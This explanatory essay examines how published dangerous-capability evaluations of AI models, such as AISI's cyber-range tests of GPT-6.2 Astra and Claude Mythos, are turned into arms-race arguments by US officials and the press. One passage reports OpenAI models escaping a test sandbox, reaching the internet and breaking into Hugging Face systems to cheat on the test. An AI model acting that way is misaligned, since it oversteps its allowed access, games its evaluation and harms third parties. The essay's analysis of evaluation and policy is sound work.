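# How published findings of dangerous AI capabilities are used to argue for an AI arms race

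## What is a dangerous-capability finding, and how does it become an argument for racing?

A dangerous-capability finding is published evidence that an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping an untrained person make a virus. Companies that build large AI models and some governments test for these abilities, and many of the results become public. The people who publish findings mostly mean them as warnings. Politicians, officials and executives also cite them in a different debate, about whether the United States or China leads in AI and how fast the leader has to move to stay ahead.

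*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts an impressive AI skill as dangerous only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Carter Musheno, who wrote the guide, compares the harm to a raised gate and a person's money, skill and equipment to a ladder, to which an AI model adds rungs. A state laboratory may need only one more rung to reach the gate, while a novice with the same model is still far below it.

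### Who publishes findings, and why

Most findings come from the labs, the companies that develop the models. A lab usually reports its tests in a system card, a document that it publishes around the time it releases a new model and that also describes the model's safeguards. In its card for GPT-6.2, released on 17 November 2026, OpenAI rated both versions of the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its risk framework, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Labs also publish threat reports about misuse they have caught on their services, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malicious software.

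Governments run their own testing bodies. Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and within about two years it had studied more than 30 leading systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Evaluators independent of labs and governments, such as the research non-profit METR, do similar work.

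The practice of testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and publishing the results took shape in 2023. That March, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described an outside group's test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. In July, seven American companies promised the White House they would test their models before release and publicly report what the models could do.

A lab that publishes a finding usually has more than one reason. The first is to warn defenders, since a hospital or a bank cannot prepare for a kind of attack it has never heard of. Government testers share that aim. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, about an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, ends with advice on security updates and access controls. Labs also want governments to know what is coming. A lab that has committed to danger thresholds in advance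 has to tell people when a model crosses one, and disclosure laws have begun to turn some of these promises into legal duties. Labs also have a commercial motive, because a frightening test result is evidence that the product is good.

### What the tests measure

Cyber tests measure whether a model can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to get in. The hardest ones use a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to work through by itself. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* gave results for a range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9 reports that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, and that the median successful run cost about $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had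 released in July, failed every time.

AISI reported this result with caveats. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, though the public versions have them on. No security team was monitoring the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would.

Biology studies usually measure how much a model helps a person compared with the tools that person already has. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If one person in ten succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about one in three succeeded with the model, which is less than 4.7 times as many. A protocol is also only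 a written plan. In a separate trial, 153 people did laboratory work, and the models of mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed its stages.

Autonomy tests measure how much a model can do without human help. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the horizon at 16 minutes, meaning that the model should succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert that long. Researchers also track how fast the horizon grows. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it was doubling every 8 months, or growing a little under threefold a year. In February 2026, AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Two newer models beat even the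 faster trend. There is little evidence on long tasks, since only six in the set take an expert eight hours or more. But AISI limits how much text a model may process per task, so its figures understate what the models can do.

AISI has also published RepliBench, a set of tests for early signs that a model could copy itself. Some evidence about autonomy comes from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

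### Rhetoric, racing and the security dilemma

Arms race rhetoric is public argument that treats AI as a contest between rivals in which falling behind is the main danger. Racing is conduct: a lab or a state speeds up development, or cuts safety work, because of what a rival is doing or what it believes the rival is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes racing in similar terms and lists what is lost: caution, safety research, and the chance to notice signs of danger. A senator who tells a hearing that China is months behind is using rhetoric. A lab that drops two weeks of testing because a competitor has set a launch date is racing, even if nobody there mentions China. People easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other, partly because speeches are public, unlike decisions to shorten a test.

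Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, made an early distinction between the race narrative and an actual race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they assessed the risks of both, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They acknowledged that the rhetoric had some basis, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced that it meant to lead. But they also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation, and asked what researchers should do about the problem. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their work, states more bluntly that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes safety precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely.

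Dangerous-capability findings did not create the story of an AI race, but they can give it newer and more specific evidence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China's government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, faced the Senate over a privacy scandal and warned that restrictions on American companies would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. The article is openly critical of the industry, and its author has written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not an independent check on the 2018 paper, but the dates are enough to show that the race story came before the findings.

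A warning published in London or San Francisco might affect what a rival does, and the usual explanation is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. One state takes steps for its own safety, another sees them as a threat and responds in kind, and both may end up less safe although neither wanted a contest. Hacking ability fits this pattern well because the same model can find a flaw to repair it or to exploit it. When a British institute shows that an American model can take over a well-built network, British companies get a warning, but a Chinese official may read the same finding as news that an American company has a powerful weapon.

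AI may make the dilemma worse than it was with earlier weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may reach quite different views of the balance of power. They add that some people expect the first country with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to dominate the world, and that this expectation could set off an intense arms race. Public test results might ease the problem a little by giving both sides the same numbers, but they might also convince each side that the other is close to a decisive advantage.

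### From a test result to "we must go faster"

A test report has the form "this model did X under conditions Y". To conclude from it that "we must go faster", a speaker has to add a claim that someone could use X against us, a claim about who is ahead, a claim that speed helps, and then a policy. Speakers rarely state all of these steps. The Zero Energy result is a good example for examining them because it is about as strong as published findings get.

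The test supports the claim about threat because it shows that a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new attack on a network with serious defences. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". But the test leaves out the attacker, who would have to get hold of such a model without its safeguards and use it on a network where people are watching for intruders. CSIS recommends that testers state which actor they have in mind, what that actor already has, and which obstacles remain. A speaker who wants to argue that a finding shows a threat has to supply the same information.

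The result doesn't support any claim about which company or country is ahead, because the three models AISI ran on Zero Energy were all made by OpenAI. In other tests, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Both open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly assessed another Chinese model in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), comparing it with others on a benchmark of whether models can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. These tests are better evidence of who is ahead, but they cover only one skill and only released models. A country's position in AI also depends on its chips,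 on what its labs have not released, and on how widely its companies and armed forces use the technology.

No capability test can show that speed helps, because that depends on how decisive AI turns out to be and on how the rival reacts. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Getting the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country which refrains from racing makes its opponent substantially less likely to race, and that racing makes sense only if the opponent races too. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless. This is a large gap, because many hawks (people who favour a hard line towards China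 in AI policy) believe their country is in that situation.

The strongest argument for speed is probably cyber defence. CSIS wants defenders to be using cyber-capable AI before attackers are, and cites a US government competition in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown software flaws and produced 11 patches. "Go faster" can mean getting existing models to defenders quickly or training stronger models sooner, and this is an argument for the first, from which the second does not follow.

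The premise that America is in an AI race with China does not settle much about policy by itself, because it can support both restricting and expanding exports. According to Transformer, officials under President Biden used the race to justify limits on chip exports. Officials under President Trump have used it to justify lighter regulation and the spread of American technology abroad, and the chipmaker Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

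### Four arguments from the same finding

People draw four main arguments from dangerous-capability findings. The sentences in the table are invented, and each could follow the same test result.

| Argument | Invented example | What the speaker has to add to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from the lead | "Our model beat the hardest hacking test ever built, so we are ahead, and we have to stay there." | Rivals' models would do worse, and the lead is worth what it costs to keep. |
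| Argument from the threat | "Beijing will have a model like this within months, so we must move first or cut off its chips." | The rival will get the ability soon and use it, and our move would prevent that. |
| Argument against regulation | "This technology will decide the century, and every month our labs spend on paperwork is a gift to China." | AI is decisive, the rules really slow the labs, and the rival will not slow down. |
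| Argument for restraint | "If a model can already do this, nobody should train a stronger one until outsiders have tested it." | Delay or testing would reduce the danger, and rivals would agree or could not exploit the pause. |

The argument from the lead and the argument from the threat are in tension because the first requires a comfortable gap between the rivals and the second requires a small one. Speakers often combine them by saying that their side is ahead but won't be for long. That position is at least consistent, and a measured gap of a few months would fit it. Like the other two, the argument for restraint needs extra claims. Zero Energy does not show that a pause would work or that China would join one.

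The argument against regulation depends least on any test. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and AI companies use national-security language to hold back domestic rules and to reduce international agreements to statements of principle. Zuckerberg made a version of the argument in 2018 about facial recognition. A finding like Zero Energy makes it easier to believe that AI is decisive, but it doesn't show how much a given rule would slow a lab down.

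## How does a finding change between the test and the political speech?

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a good case for following a finding from the test into politics. Britain's AISI published exact results about it, with caveats. Two months later an American senator told a hearing that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified computer systems. The senator was describing a different test, which American intelligence agencies ran and have not published. The claim changed again as others repeated it.

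### What Anthropic announced and what AISI measured

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* (2026), it considered the model too good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. The company instead set up Project Glasswing, a restricted programme in which chosen organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers find them. In June, TechSpot put the number of partners at roughly 200, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan and the Linux Foundation. Finley (2026) recalled in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that Anthropic had presented the programme as protection against "severe" consequences for public safety, national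 security and the economy.

TechSpot reported that Mythos had uncovered thousands of flaws in real software by June. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and 271 were in a single version of the Firefox browser. Good Morning America, the ABC programme, told its audience that Mythos could "exploit" thousands of bugs, which is a stronger claim. Exploiting a flaw means using it in an attack. That can take a lot of work after the flaw is found, and some flaws are useless to an attacker because another defence blocks the attack.

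AISI tested whether Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities as well as find them. It first gave the model capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos was the first model to complete it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which is also made by Anthropic.

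With only ten attempts, 3 successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). The result may also understate what Mythos can do, because its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on text.

AISI cautions on its page that the target was easy. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The simulation had no security staff defending it and lacked defensive software that real networks often have, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, built around systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once given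 access to the network, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

For a government, that was probably the most important question the evaluation left open. The senator's claim seemed to answer it.

### One sentence at a Senate hearing

On 11 June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on AI whose title ended with the words "American Dominance". The committee's page for *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, who came from a trade association, two think tanks and the research institute AI Now. Nobody from Anthropic or an intelligence agency testified. Much of the discussion was about China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, used part of her time to ask for votes on three bills meant to keep China from getting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on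 National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026).

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said the information came from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect secret government networks, and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force.

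Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of the remark. There, Warner was thankful that the company with such a model was Anthropic, and warned against relying on voluntary testing when the next chief executive might be less ethical. Warner was therefore using the break-in as evidence for compulsory testing, which is a form of the argument for restraint. But the passage begins with a call to "put pedal to the metal", so Warner seems to have wanted speed as well as tests. The longer wording is less certain than the sentence about classified systems, because the Associated Press also quotes that sentence and the committee's page has no transcript.

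The part about testing does fit what Senator Mark Warner did next. In a floor speech on 21 July, which his office published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), he announced a bill that would require secure testing for the most advanced models.

The remark seems to have drawn little attention at first. New Kerala's *US Senate Hearing Highlights AI Race With China, Bipartisan Concerns* (2026), a news agency report published the next day, covered chips, jobs and the contest with Beijing but did not mention the remark.

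### Ten days later

The sentence began to spread widely on the weekend of 20 and 21 June. A likely reason is that The Economist had reported it in a briefing about the American government's decision to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. The briefing went online on 14 June and appeared in the print edition of 20 June. A user of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, shared The Economist's *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026) under a new title that attributed the words to the "NSA director" and did not mention Warner. According to Virtual Uncle, other people posted the quotation with the caption "BREAKING: NSA confirms". Some of the early posts mentioned "classified test systems", although the word "test" is not in Warner's sentence. Others did not indicate that there had been a test.

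The NSA had confirmed nothing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* said so in its text, but its headline suggested otherwise. TechSpot's article of 22 June also had "cracked" in its headline, though its text described an authorised red-team exercise, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to find the weak points. TechSpot called the remark "Senate testimony", but Rudd had not testified at the hearing. Warner, a committee member, was recalling what Rudd had said. Even Virtual Uncle's post, which was written to correct the rumour, refers to "the Rudd testimony".

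Commentators soon connected Warner's sentence with the export controls that the government had placed on Anthropic's models on 12 June, the day after the hearing. TechSpot's full headline adds that the hacking "would explain the ban", and its article calls the sentence the most cited explanation for the government's speed. Virtual Uncle argued that the sentence showed officials were worried about the model's ability itself, not a gap in its safeguards that Anthropic could close. These interpretations made the controls look like a reasonable response to a proven weapon.

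The dates are weak evidence that the NSA's test led to the controls. On 4 August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the controls, in a letter his office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They wrote that the government had cited an undisclosed security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The letter does not mention the break-ins. It would have been a natural place to do so if Warner thought they had caused the controls, though secrecy rules might have prevented it.

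### The correction and the headlines after it

On Tuesday 23 June an unnamed American official gave the Associated Press a milder account, which Finley reported. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing, and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment.

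In Finley's account, the official corrects only what the figure of "hours" refers to, which is finding flaws, and does not claim that Mythos failed to get in. The model may have exploited some of the flaws later, and AISI's results show that it can exploit flaws without help on weaker systems. So Warner may have been loosely describing something that did happen, or may have had the central fact wrong. The correction is also no better sourced than Warner's claim, since it comes from one anonymous person and Warner named the general.

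After 23 June every newsroom had a reason to drop "broke into", and most of the main headlines did. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) explained in its second paragraph the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them, and noted that a more dramatic version had been spreading faster than the facts. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* (Fadilpašić, 2026) had an equally careful headline, but the summary published with it said the US government had "confirmed" the matter, which was too strong a word for a claim from one anonymous official.

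Other outlets kept a stronger verb than "found" in a headline, link title or subheading. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) ran above an article about vulnerabilities that the NSA had reportedly discovered in its own systems during tests. Euronews' on-page headline, *Anthropic's Mythos AI found flaws in classified US systems within hours* (2026), used an accurate verb, but the title it set for shared links used "cracked". Both versions cited "officials", in the plural. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, ran Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) on 25 June. Reuters attributed the statements carefully, but the subheading above its text said that the NSA chief had said Mythos "broke into" the systems, and did not mention Warner.

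Of these five outlets, only Gizmodo used the stronger verb in its main headline, and two others used it in a subheading or a sharing title. Five articles are too few to represent all the coverage. But in these, the mistakes were mostly in the parts people see without opening the article, and anyone who read the full text would usually have learned that this was a test.

### What dropped out, and which arguments gained

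| What dropped out | How it happened | Which argument gains |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | AISI lists them for its own test. Warner's sentence has none. | Argument from the threat |
| The difference between finding and exploiting a flaw | Rudd or Warner chose "broke into". Headline writers added "cracked" and "hacked". | Argument from the threat |
| The speaker | Warner's memory of Rudd's words became "NSA confirms". | Any argument that cites the sentence |
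| Comparison with other models | AISI gives one. Warner's sentence does not. | Argument from the lead |
| The call for mandatory testing | People quoted the break-in without the sentence around it. | All the race arguments, because restraint loses its evidence |

The change of verb makes Mythos sound like a weapon. A model that finds flaws in the government's networks, in an exercise the government has approved, helps the people who run those networks repair them, which was the purpose of Glasswing. Describing the model as breaking into the same networks leads people to wonder what would happen if an enemy had it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which published the warning, made this argument from the threat on Good Morning America. "Imagine if China had built Mythos," he said, adding that China would have used it to attack the United States.

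The missing comparison with other models also matters because Mythos's lead is disputed. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift its controls on the Mythos models. They wrote that the models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks", the Associated Press reported. The signatories had an interest in the outcome because they wanted the models back for their own defensive work. AISI's April figures only partly support their claim. Mythos was clearly ahead, since no other model had finished the 32 steps, but Opus 4.6 was already completing half of them.

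Without a comparison to other models, a listener is likely to assume that only Mythos could have done this. That assumption helps the argument from the lead and makes it seem sensible to keep foreigners from using the model. If several models can do nearly the same, restricting access to one of them denies a rival much less. Including the comparison would not end the talk of a race, however, because a small gap supports the argument from the threat.

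Dropping the test conditions and the weaker verb made Mythos look more dangerous, which people on every side of the debate can use. A model that really could break into almost every classified system in hours would strengthen the argument for restraint as well as the argument for racing. Of the omissions, leaving out Warner's call for mandatory testing most clearly favoured racing. If the longer version of the remark is right, Warner offered the sentence as evidence for testing American models at home, but it circulated mainly as an explanation for keeping them from foreigners.

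### What is still unknown about the test

Nobody has said publicly how many systems the agencies tested, so "almost all" is a share of an unknown total. IBTimes UK's text refers to nearly every system that Mythos "was tested against", which could be far fewer than all the government's classified systems. It is also unclear whether the systems were live. Constantin describes agencies running Mythos against their own classified environments. The blog Virtual Uncle says they used replicas, but this is an inference that no official has confirmed.

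This account lacks the details that AISI gave about the conditions of its own test. The public does not know whether the agencies gave Mythos a login or a map of the network, how much people helped it, or whether defenders were watching and trying to stop it. The public also does not know how serious the flaws were, whether Mythos exploited any of them, or whether the agencies have since repaired them. No results have been published for another model or a team of human experts on the same systems, although "not in weeks" suggests that Rudd or Warner was thinking of human speed. The version of the model is also uncertain, because Anthropic had both Mythos Preview and the newer Mythos 5 by June, and Finley's report refers only to "Mythos".

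Depending on these details, Warner's sentence could be a fair summary of very different results. If the agencies copied ten ageing systems, gave the model an ordinary user's account on each, switched off the monitoring, and saw it get into nine, the result would be roughly in line with what AISI had already published in April. If they pointed it at hundreds of live networks from the outside, with defenders on duty, and it got into most of them, the finding would be far more serious than anything in AISI's evaluation.

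More information about the test may be slow to come. Reuters cited a New York Times report that the NSA had lost access to Mythos during the government's dispute with Anthropic, which would make it harder for the agency to repeat the test. IBTimes UK reported that the government body that vets such models had recently been told to stop publishing its reports. In a speech on 21 July, Warner did not mention the test and described the danger in weaker terms than in June, saying that advanced models can "help identify cyber vulnerabilities".

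## What do American legislators and officials argue from the findings?

On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited it at a Wall Street Journal event in Washington as evidence that America would stay ahead of China. The Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* reports that he dismissed a suggestion that China was catching up rapidly. He put the American lead at just three to six months, but he called Mythos a "step function change" in ability and said that after such a jump "it's very difficult to catch up".

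Days earlier, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, had summoned Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting because they feared that the same model would make cyberattacks more dangerous. Bessent thus treated the model as both a warning and good news, so it is more useful to sort statements by argument than to sort politicians into camps.

### Arguments from the lead

Bessent's two claims are hard to reconcile. If Chinese labs are three to six months behind, they have presumably been matching each American model within about half a year. For that to stop, Mythos would have to be unusually hard to copy. No published test shows that it is, and AISI's figures suggest that open models, the best of which are Chinese, have been getting closer to the leading models in hacking.

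On 23 June Bessent gave a different reason for keeping the lead. He told the Economic Club of New York that China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a news report that the Office of Senator Banks reprinted on its website. The two governments had agreed in May to hold formal talks on AI governance. If Bessent is right, people who want joint limits on AI also have a reason to want an American lead. But China may have had other reasons to talk, and Bessent cited no test in the quoted remarks.

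Legislators often argue that America must stay ahead in AI without mentioning any finding. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 11 June, where Mark Warner made his remark about Mythos and classified systems, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the country could not let China "or any other adversary gain a technological edge". Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, said no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI. Neither Scott nor Banks, as quoted, tied his point to a test result. Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, summarised the message of the lawmakers and witnesses: America, not China, must write the next chapter of responsible innovation.

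Members of Congress were already calling AI an arms race before Mythos was public. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) collects several examples from January. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the United States "is in an AI arms race with China" while his committee was considering environmental waivers for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, a Republican from Kentucky, used the race to argue for more coal power, and Gregory Meeks, a Democrat from New York, used it to argue for tighter limits on chip exports. Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, worried that the phrase had become "commonplace" and asked what strategies lay behind it.

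Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, used the race to argue for publishing test results. His *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), dated 26 June, responded to reports that the administration had told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its findings. Budd asked two White House officials to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", partly because CAISI had shown the public how leading Chinese models compared with American ones. He also wrote that its work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, helped businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms".

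Budd's letter shows that race arguments don't always favour secrecy, but its case for openness is stronger for some findings than for others. Findings that a Chinese model is weak or insecure serve the purpose Budd described, but a finding that an American model can break into networks serves it less clearly, and his reasoning would not necessarily protect a tester who wanted to publish one.

### Arguments from the threat

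In early June, days after President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on AI and hacking. Its Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, said the federal government "cannot be the last to understand" what the new models can do. The news agency IANS describes the testimony in *AI Cyber Risks, China Concerns Dominate US Hearing* (2026).

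Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, said her team had found the first evidence that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Later in the hearing, when the discussion turned to China, she said, "I don't think there's prize for second place in the AI race."

The criminals' exploit does not by itself support that conclusion, because it shows only that models already in use can help attackers, which would be true whichever country was ahead. Joyce added evidence about a state adversary, saying that Chinese hacking groups had already shown they could get into critical infrastructure networks. Her argument therefore names an attacker with a record, which most versions of the argument from the threat do not. But she still needs a reason to think that a better American model would keep those groups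 out.

Other witnesses drew different conclusions. Jack Cable, who heads the security company Corridor and used to advise the government's cyber agency, CISA, wanted governments and companies to prevent flaws in software before it goes into use. Doing so would help no matter who leads in AI. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, warned that AI could greatly expand government surveillance. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned that foreign competitors could copy American models.

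Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued on 25 June that even a tiny lead matters. Speaking at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, he imagined America getting a flaw-finding model six days before China. Americans could use that time to fix the flaws it found, whereas China could use the same lead to attack.

A head start helps defenders, but six days is probably too short for most of them. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank brief, cites a survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed security updates monthly or more often. In most sectors, organisations installed them quarterly or less often. Attackers also learn where a flaw was once its repair is published. By April 2026, according to the brief, they started exploiting a flaw an average of 20 hours after its disclosure.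 Six days might be enough for a large software company to write a repair, but a water utility would need months to install it. A lead of several months would help much more if people used it to get repairs installed.

Mast's preferred policy does not depend on the hacking results either. At the same event, he said America could stay ahead by keeping its AI chips from China, according to another article on the Office of Senator Banks (2026) website. He had introduced a bill on chip exports in December 2025, four months before Mythos.

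### Alarm and calls for testing

Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, saw Mythos at a closed demonstration. According to The News International's *It's scary* (28 June 2026), he told the news outlet Punchbowl that Anthropic had asked the model to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts, and it did. Mythos then found and repaired the same flaw, he said. "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is," Garbarino said. He also gave his impression that 95% of his colleagues did not understand what was going on.

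Garbarino's reaction does not fit neatly under any of the four arguments. He praised Trump's executive order and backed a proposal for a federal framework of AI rules by two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He did not mention China in the quoted remarks. His evidence was weaker than a published test, because the company that built the model chose the task and ran the demonstration. The report gives no details about the banking system, which was presumably a mock-up.

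In the longer version of his 11 June remark, Warner argued more clearly for restraint, using the Mythos test to call for compulsory testing. Other legislators had worries about AI that were largely unrelated to hacking tests. Members of both parties described their fears at a House subcommittee's roundtable on 16 April, and *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Representative Min's office, lists several. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. John McGuire, a Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because of its "moral" conclusions.

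### Arguments against regulation and the executive order of 2 June

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the White House invited leading AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on advanced AI, then abruptly postponed the signing. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and everyone else, and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". He signed an order less than two weeks later. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that its text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May.

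The race argument therefore caused a short delay and changed little in the final text. It may have had more influence earlier, when officials decided to make the scheme voluntary, but nobody outside the government can check that from the two versions.

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), combines the argument against regulation with a response to the new hacking abilities. In the first paragraph, Trump credits America's lead partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". In the next, he acknowledges that advanced AI brings new national security concerns. The order does not name Mythos or any other model.

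Most of the order concerns defence. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 30 days to set up a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It also told CISA to help hospitals, local banks and utilities get access to AI security tools.

The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for new models. Agencies would develop a classified set of cyber tests, and the head of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence for releasing a model.

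The table sorts the main statements described so far.

| Argument | Speaker, date and setting | Finding cited |
|---|---|---|
| From the lead | Bessent, 14 April, Wall Street Journal event | Mythos |
| From the lead | Bessent, 23 June, Economic Club of New York | None in the quoted remarks |
| From the lead | Scott and Banks, 11 June, Senate Banking hearing | None in the quoted remarks |
| From the lead, used to defend publishing | Budd, 26 June, letter to two White House officials | CAISI's comparisons and its work on flaws in DeepSeek's models |
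| From the threat | Joyce (a Google witness), early June, House cyber hearing | Criminals' use of AI to make a zero-day exploit |
| From the threat | Mast, 25 June, Hudson Institute | No specific test, only models that find flaws |
| Against regulation | Trump, late May, Oval Office | None in the quoted remarks |
| For restraint, with a call for speed | Warner, 11 June, Senate Banking hearing | The intelligence agencies' unpublished test of Mythos |
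| Unclear, but wants action | Garbarino, reported 28 June, after a closed demonstration | Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos on a banking system |

### The export controls of June 2026

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went much further and told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public model built on Mythos, with safeguards meant to keep users from its strongest hacking abilities. Mythos 5, a newer version of Mythos itself, was also in use. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

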